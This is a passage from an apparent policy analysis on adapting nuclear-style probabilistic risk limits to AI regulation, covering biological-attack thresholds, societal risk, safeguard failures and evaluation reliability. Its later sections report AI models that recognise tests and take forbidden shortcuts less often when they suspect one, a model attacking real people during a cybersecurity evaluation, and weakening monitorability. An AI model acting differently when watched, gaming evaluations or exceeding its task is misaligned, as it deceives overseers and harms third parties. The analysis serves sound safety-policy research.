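For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues tried the same method and concluded they had too little evidence to produce a number. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Language models mainly help with information, while some of the hardest stages require materials and laboratory skill. If attackers almost always fail at those stages, even excellent advice adds little to their chance of completing an attack.

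This argument has a limit, because attackers may have several ways through a stage. If they can obtain a pathogen by either of two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, their chance is 19%, so an analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the danger. In addition, most existing tests measure planning and other knowledge, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps people prepare or release a biological agent.

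*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a way to apply PRA to AI more generally. Assessors systematically sample the ways a system could be hazardous, instead of starting with a list of known failures. They then trace each hazard forward to possible harms and backward to its causes, and record their reasoning in a workbook.

Loss of control may not suit a step-by-step model, since it could develop through many small changes in how people use and supervise a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore uses two qualitative methods, one to find unsafe actions that the people or software meant to control a system could take, and another to find danger that builds up through ordinary variations in work, without any single failure. Such methods can reveal weaknesses that a chain of probabilities would miss,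 but they produce no estimate to compare with a limit.

### No record and divided experts

The most basic objection to all these figures is that nobody can check them against experience, because no AI catastrophe has happened. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety, since four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, are compatible with a yearly probability as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant while the models became far more capable.

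Experts disagree widely about the size of existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 AI researchers. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A regulator who based a limit on the mean would assume a risk about three times as large as one who used the median.

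Language models' answers to the same question varied much less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models that learned from similar text can agree without being right, so a study that uses them as simulated experts may report much less uncertainty than human experts have.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have catastrophic results within five years. The estimate was at least 10% for 18 of them. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or immense harm to something intangible such as democracy. At the NRC's $9 million for a statistical life, a million deaths are worth $9 trillion, or 90 times the financial threshold, so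 experts who gave the same probability may have had very different events in mind.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the concern that an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so no model with any chance of causing one could pass. Counting lives makes the severity finite, but a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The result would depend almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well. The paper points to the British test of gross disproportion, which avoids a fixed limit but still requires some idea of how much risk further effort would remove.

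Supporters of quantification reply that other industries also rely on expert judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC's use of it, but the experts who estimated how often reactor pipes break had decades of pipe failures to study.

Numerical estimates make disagreements easier to see. Two experts who call a risk "severe" may not notice that one expects 10 ransomware gangs and the other 40. In the ransomware study, human experts differed much more over the number of attackers and the damage than over the chance that each step would succeed. Investigators can partly measure both the number of attackers and the damage. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports required by the EU and California to improve such estimates. Those reports will help most with common crimes like ransomware, and much less with biological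 attacks or loss of control, where the first serious incident could be the catastrophe.

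## Whether AI regulation could pair numbers with a qualitative standard

Several groups that want numerical limits on AI risk take nuclear regulation as a model. Koessler and colleagues single out American nuclear regulators for using risk limits mainly to decide which safety measures to require in general, whereas most industries check each decision against a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, takes inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study but warns that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five sectors combine estimates of overall risk with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable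 events, and the paper calls for the same in AI.

A regulator that copied the NRC would need six things:

| Part | Nuclear version | Closest AI version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal standard | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Developers justify the remaining risk as acceptable | A regulator's finding before release |
| Harm objective | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | State laws define how severe a catastrophe is | A probability |
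| Surrogate | CDF and LERF | Capability thresholds | A derivation from harm |
| Weighing rule | Five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Developers' own frameworks | A common rule |
| Price of further reduction | $5,200 per person-rem | No agreed figure | A value for avoided harm |
| Independent reviewer | NRC staff and the ACRS | Government institutes and private testers | Authority over release |

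Legislators could write a qualitative standard for AI in one sentence. "Adequate protection" has force without a number because the NRC must find that the standard is met before a reactor can operate, and it can refuse. The same words in an AI law would have much less force if the finding were left to the developer, which profits from releasing the model.

### One person's risk and everyone's risk

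The NRC's prompt-death objective works out at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, it allows an average of one death among them every 2,000 years. A widely used AI model has no such neighborhood. For 340 million Americans, the same limit allows

340 million × (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 170 expected deaths a year.

Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally and the harm could happen anywhere. Applied to 8 billion people, the limit would allow 4,000 deaths a year.

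The regulator must also decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. The NRC applies its objectives plant by plant, and few people live near more than one plant. But every frontier model can affect everyone. If 20 models each reached the limit, together they would cause an average of 3,400 American deaths a year. A combined limit would prevent this, though someone would have to divide it among the developers.

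Even a combined limit of 170 deaths would miss an important difference. Compare a technology that kills 170 Americans every year, in separate incidents, with one that has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing all of them:

| | Separate incidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death (per year) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected deaths (per year) | 170 | 170 |
| Chance that more than a million people die (per year) | Practically zero | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
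| Expected deaths with the ACRS's 1980 weighting | 170 | About 8,600 |

The last row raises the number of deaths in each event to the power of 1.2, as the ACRS proposed for early deaths in reactor accidents. Without such a weighting, neither a limit on individual risk nor a limit on expected deaths distinguishes the two technologies. Yet the catastrophe is clearly worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing and leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a regulator can investigate and tighten the rules after a year with 170 deaths.

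AI therefore also needs a societal limit, which the NRC's health objectives do not provide. Koessler and colleagues treat the 50-mile cancer objective in the NRC's 1983 trial safety goals as a societal limit, but it limited individual risk.

In 1981, two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a better form, a "limit line" that gave an acceptable frequency for each number of deaths. According to the NRC's history, they offered two versions, which allowed 100 and 0.1 later cancer deaths at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Engineering could not settle this thousandfold difference, because the choice depends on how much society wants to avoid large accidents.

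Suppose the line for AI allows an event that kills 1,000 people once in a million years, the most lenient figure that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that kills 340 million people must have a yearly probability below 3 in a trillion. No analyst could show that a probability is that low, so a regulator would have to rely on deterministic requirements for events this large. Touzet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but concede that current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees. They want more research on systems that developers can prove are safe.

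### Deriving a surrogate for biological attacks

The NRC could check its early release benchmark against the health objective because a study of the Surry plant gave the chance that a neighbor would die after a release. An AI capability threshold for biological weapons needs a similar link between a test result and deaths.

Start with the 170 expected deaths a year. In 1985 the ACRS supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective, so allow 17 deaths a year for biological attacks that AI makes possible. Suppose that two groups a year seriously attempt an attack, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The surrogate is the result of a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with or without the model. Let *u* be the increase in the share who succeed. Let *q* be the chance that a group with enough skill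 to complete those tasks would carry out a successful attack. The limit is then

2 × *u* × *q* × 10,000 ≤ 17, or *u* ≤ 0.00085 ÷ *q*.

The table shows how the threshold depends on *q*. It also gives the approximate number of people that each half of the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, if 10% of beginners succeed without the model:

| Chance that skill leads to a successful attack (*q*) | Largest increase allowed (*u*) | People needed in each group |
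|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.85 percentage points | 20,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5 percentage points | 260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 percentage points | Fewer than 10 |

Nobody can yet estimate *q*. A regulator might be able to estimate the number of attackers because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, governments have intelligence about malicious actors. But no ethical trial can measure how often laboratory skill leads to mass murder, and there have been too few attacks to estimate it from history. Touzet and colleagues list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as a subject for future research.

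Depending on which plausible value of *q* is used, the threshold ranges from an increase almost too small to detect to one so large that it hardly restricts anything. The derivation can still be used in reverse, to find the values of *q* that a given threshold assumes. A developer that sets its threshold at an increase of 10 percentage points, and accepts the other figures, is assuming that *q* is below about 1 in 120. Experts on terrorism can debate that assumption much more easily than a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

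### What an estimate could decide

Koessler and colleagues suggest several consequences when an estimate exceeds a risk limit. The company might have to commission more tests from outsiders, or notify its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. All of these leave room for judgment. A regulator should also borrow the rule from Regulatory Guide 1.174 that a low estimate does not excuse the loss of a layer of defense.

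A regulator could price further risk reductions with a break-even calculation, like the one for containment filters. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $50 million a year. At the NRC's value of $9 million per statistical life, it must prevent an average of 5.6 deaths a year to pay for itself. If the danger is an attack that kills 10,000 people, the safeguard must lower the yearly probability of such an attack by about 1 in 1,800.

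A safeguard's drawbacks include the legitimate work it prevents. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its filters will continue to block some harmless requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin. It is hard to put a monetary value on such losses. Shipping regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from the revenues and safety record of aviation, but Koessler and colleagues note that revenue may not reflect AI's contribution to science.

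### Attackers and shared weaknesses

The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals. According to a summary by the law publisher ELR, a federal appeals court found in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* that the agency had reasonably concluded that risk assessment could not meaningfully measure sabotage. An AI regulator that followed this precedent would leave deliberate cyberattacks and biological attacks out of its safety goals, though these are most of what existing AI thresholds cover.

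Attackers also change what a failure probability means. Suppose a model's training and a separate filter each miss 1 in 20 dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 400 gets past both. If a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from tricks that defeat both, the figure is

0.04² + 0.01 = 0.0116,

or about 1 in 86. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts then has a 69% chance of success, compared with 22% if the safeguards fail independently. After finding a trick that works, the attacker can use it again and sell it to others. A faulty pump does not look for the accident in which its failure would do the most damage.

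Touzet and colleagues complain that published AI estimates tend to overlook such dependencies. Better modeling would help, but the NRC's security rules offer another solution. The NRC requires plants to defend against an attacking force with specified characteristics, however likely an attack is. An AI regulator could require safeguards to withstand a test team with a specified level of skill, time and access. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers tried.

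### Models that change every few months

Reactors of one design run for decades, so their owners have time to count failures and correct their estimates. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and by November 11 outsiders were testing Fable 5.2. At that pace, a risk assessment that takes a year would describe a model the company had replaced several times.

Yearly limits can also allow short periods of high risk. The NRC's staff noted in 1998 that the health objectives are annual averages, and suggested that the agency might also need a goal for temporary conditions of much higher risk. If a flaw in an AI model's safeguards multiplied the risk by 20 for two weeks, the average for the year would rise by only 73%. The NRC used similar averaging to defend the postponed inspection at Davis-Besse. An AI limit should therefore apply to the risk at any time as well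 as to the yearly total.

Verbal risk ratings can change quickly without quantitative methods behind them. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. That was a sensible response to new evidence, but without even a rough range for either rating, outsiders cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

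### Models that recognize tests

A regulator can learn how often a valve sticks by testing it, provided the test resembles an accident. But AI models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

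A model may recognize a test without behaving better because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior.

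A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change how often it breaks a rule. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used one deliberately tempting environment.

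Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but never in ordinary use, and cheats at the two rates that peralice measured. The evaluations would show it cheating

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1%

of the time, about a quarter of the true rate of 34%. More evaluations of the same kind would narrow the error band around 8.1% without correcting it. A regulator could require developers to measure the gap by varying what the model believes, but such experiments become harder as models get better at detecting them.

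Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. This suggests that bad results should count fully against a model, but good results should count less if it may have recognized the test.

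Monitoring during use could compensate for unreliable tests, much as the NRC expects owners to monitor the effects of a change. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. If the same developer trained both models, the monitor may also miss the same problems as the model it reviews. A regulator should not count the monitor as an independent safeguard without evidence that it is one.

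### Starting with provisional numbers

Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk limits immediately. They argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. Agreeing on a limit will be difficult, which they see as a reason to start early. A limit on harm would also let companies find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas rules that name particular safeguards could quickly become outdated. Touzet and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with a predetermined limit before certifying a model for use.

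Nuclear history supports starting to use numerical goals before risk estimates are good. The NRC once said that it would continue to rely mainly on the judgment of engineers and scientists because risk assessment was not yet precise enough. It also said that not even the precursors of a large accident had yet occurred. Three Mile Island later showed that an accident could happen before risk assessment became precise enough. When the NRC tried out numerical goals in 1983, it kept them out of licensing for two years. The nuclear industry's 1981 proposal had also called for interim values, with a three-year trial.

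One reason to wait before adding numbers to an AI standard is that analysts cannot list all the harms they would need to count. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from frontier AI have not happened and have not been imagined, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown. Its proposed remedy still includes quantitative work, combined with qualitative work. Reactor analysts also miss accident sequences, but they can begin with the fuel, which contains almost all the dangerous material, whereas analysts of general-purpose AI have no equivalent starting point.

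The main qualitative alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* favors this approach and treats risk assessment as a way to build the argument for the developer and for outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that established standards allow qualitative measures of risk when they suit the purpose. A safety case can include evidence that fits no probability model, such as the reasons a model could not escape its computing environment. But it can also persuade readers because it omits a threat, and Touzet and colleagues argue that it cannot replace a systematic search for ways that harm could occur.

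*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure AI safety, which both numerical goals and a qualitative standard need. Until those tools exist, there is a good case for using provisional numbers for specific kinds of misuse, where analysts can describe the steps and collect some data. The case is poor for loss of control, because a number would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

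### A minimal design

A regulator could begin with a fairly small system:

1. Before a company releases a model above certain capability thresholds, the regulator must find reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The company has to supply the evidence.
2. The regulator publishes a provisional individual limit and a societal limit line that cover all frontier models together. During a three-year trial, it uses them to review the capability thresholds but not to approve or reject particular models.
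3. For each well-defined kind of misuse, it publishes the calculation that connects the threshold to the limits, and gives a range for every factor it does not know.
4. Safeguards must withstand a specified attacker, and a low risk estimate never excuses the loss of an independent layer. For loss of control, the company submits a safety case.
5. To require a safeguard beyond adequate protection, the regulator states how much risk it would have to remove to justify its cost.
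6. A permanent outside committee, with access to unreleased models and relevant intelligence, publishes its advice before the regulator decides.

The design would fail if officials treated the provisional limits as permits. Interim numbers can last a long time, as the NRC's $1,000 per person-rem did for 20 years, so the trial should end automatically unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence. If reviews take longer than the time between model releases, companies will press for exemptions and the committee will be judging products no longer in use.

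The combined limits would have little effect if the regulator could not oversee important developers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall it. Publishing weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than a release the company can reverse.

Unreliable tests would do the most damage, because four of the six parts depend on them. If a model hides dangerous behavior from its developer, the committee may see the same misleading results and approve the release. When the tests are unreliable, the regulator should withhold its finding unless other safeguards would keep the public safe even if the model behaved much worse than it did in the tests.
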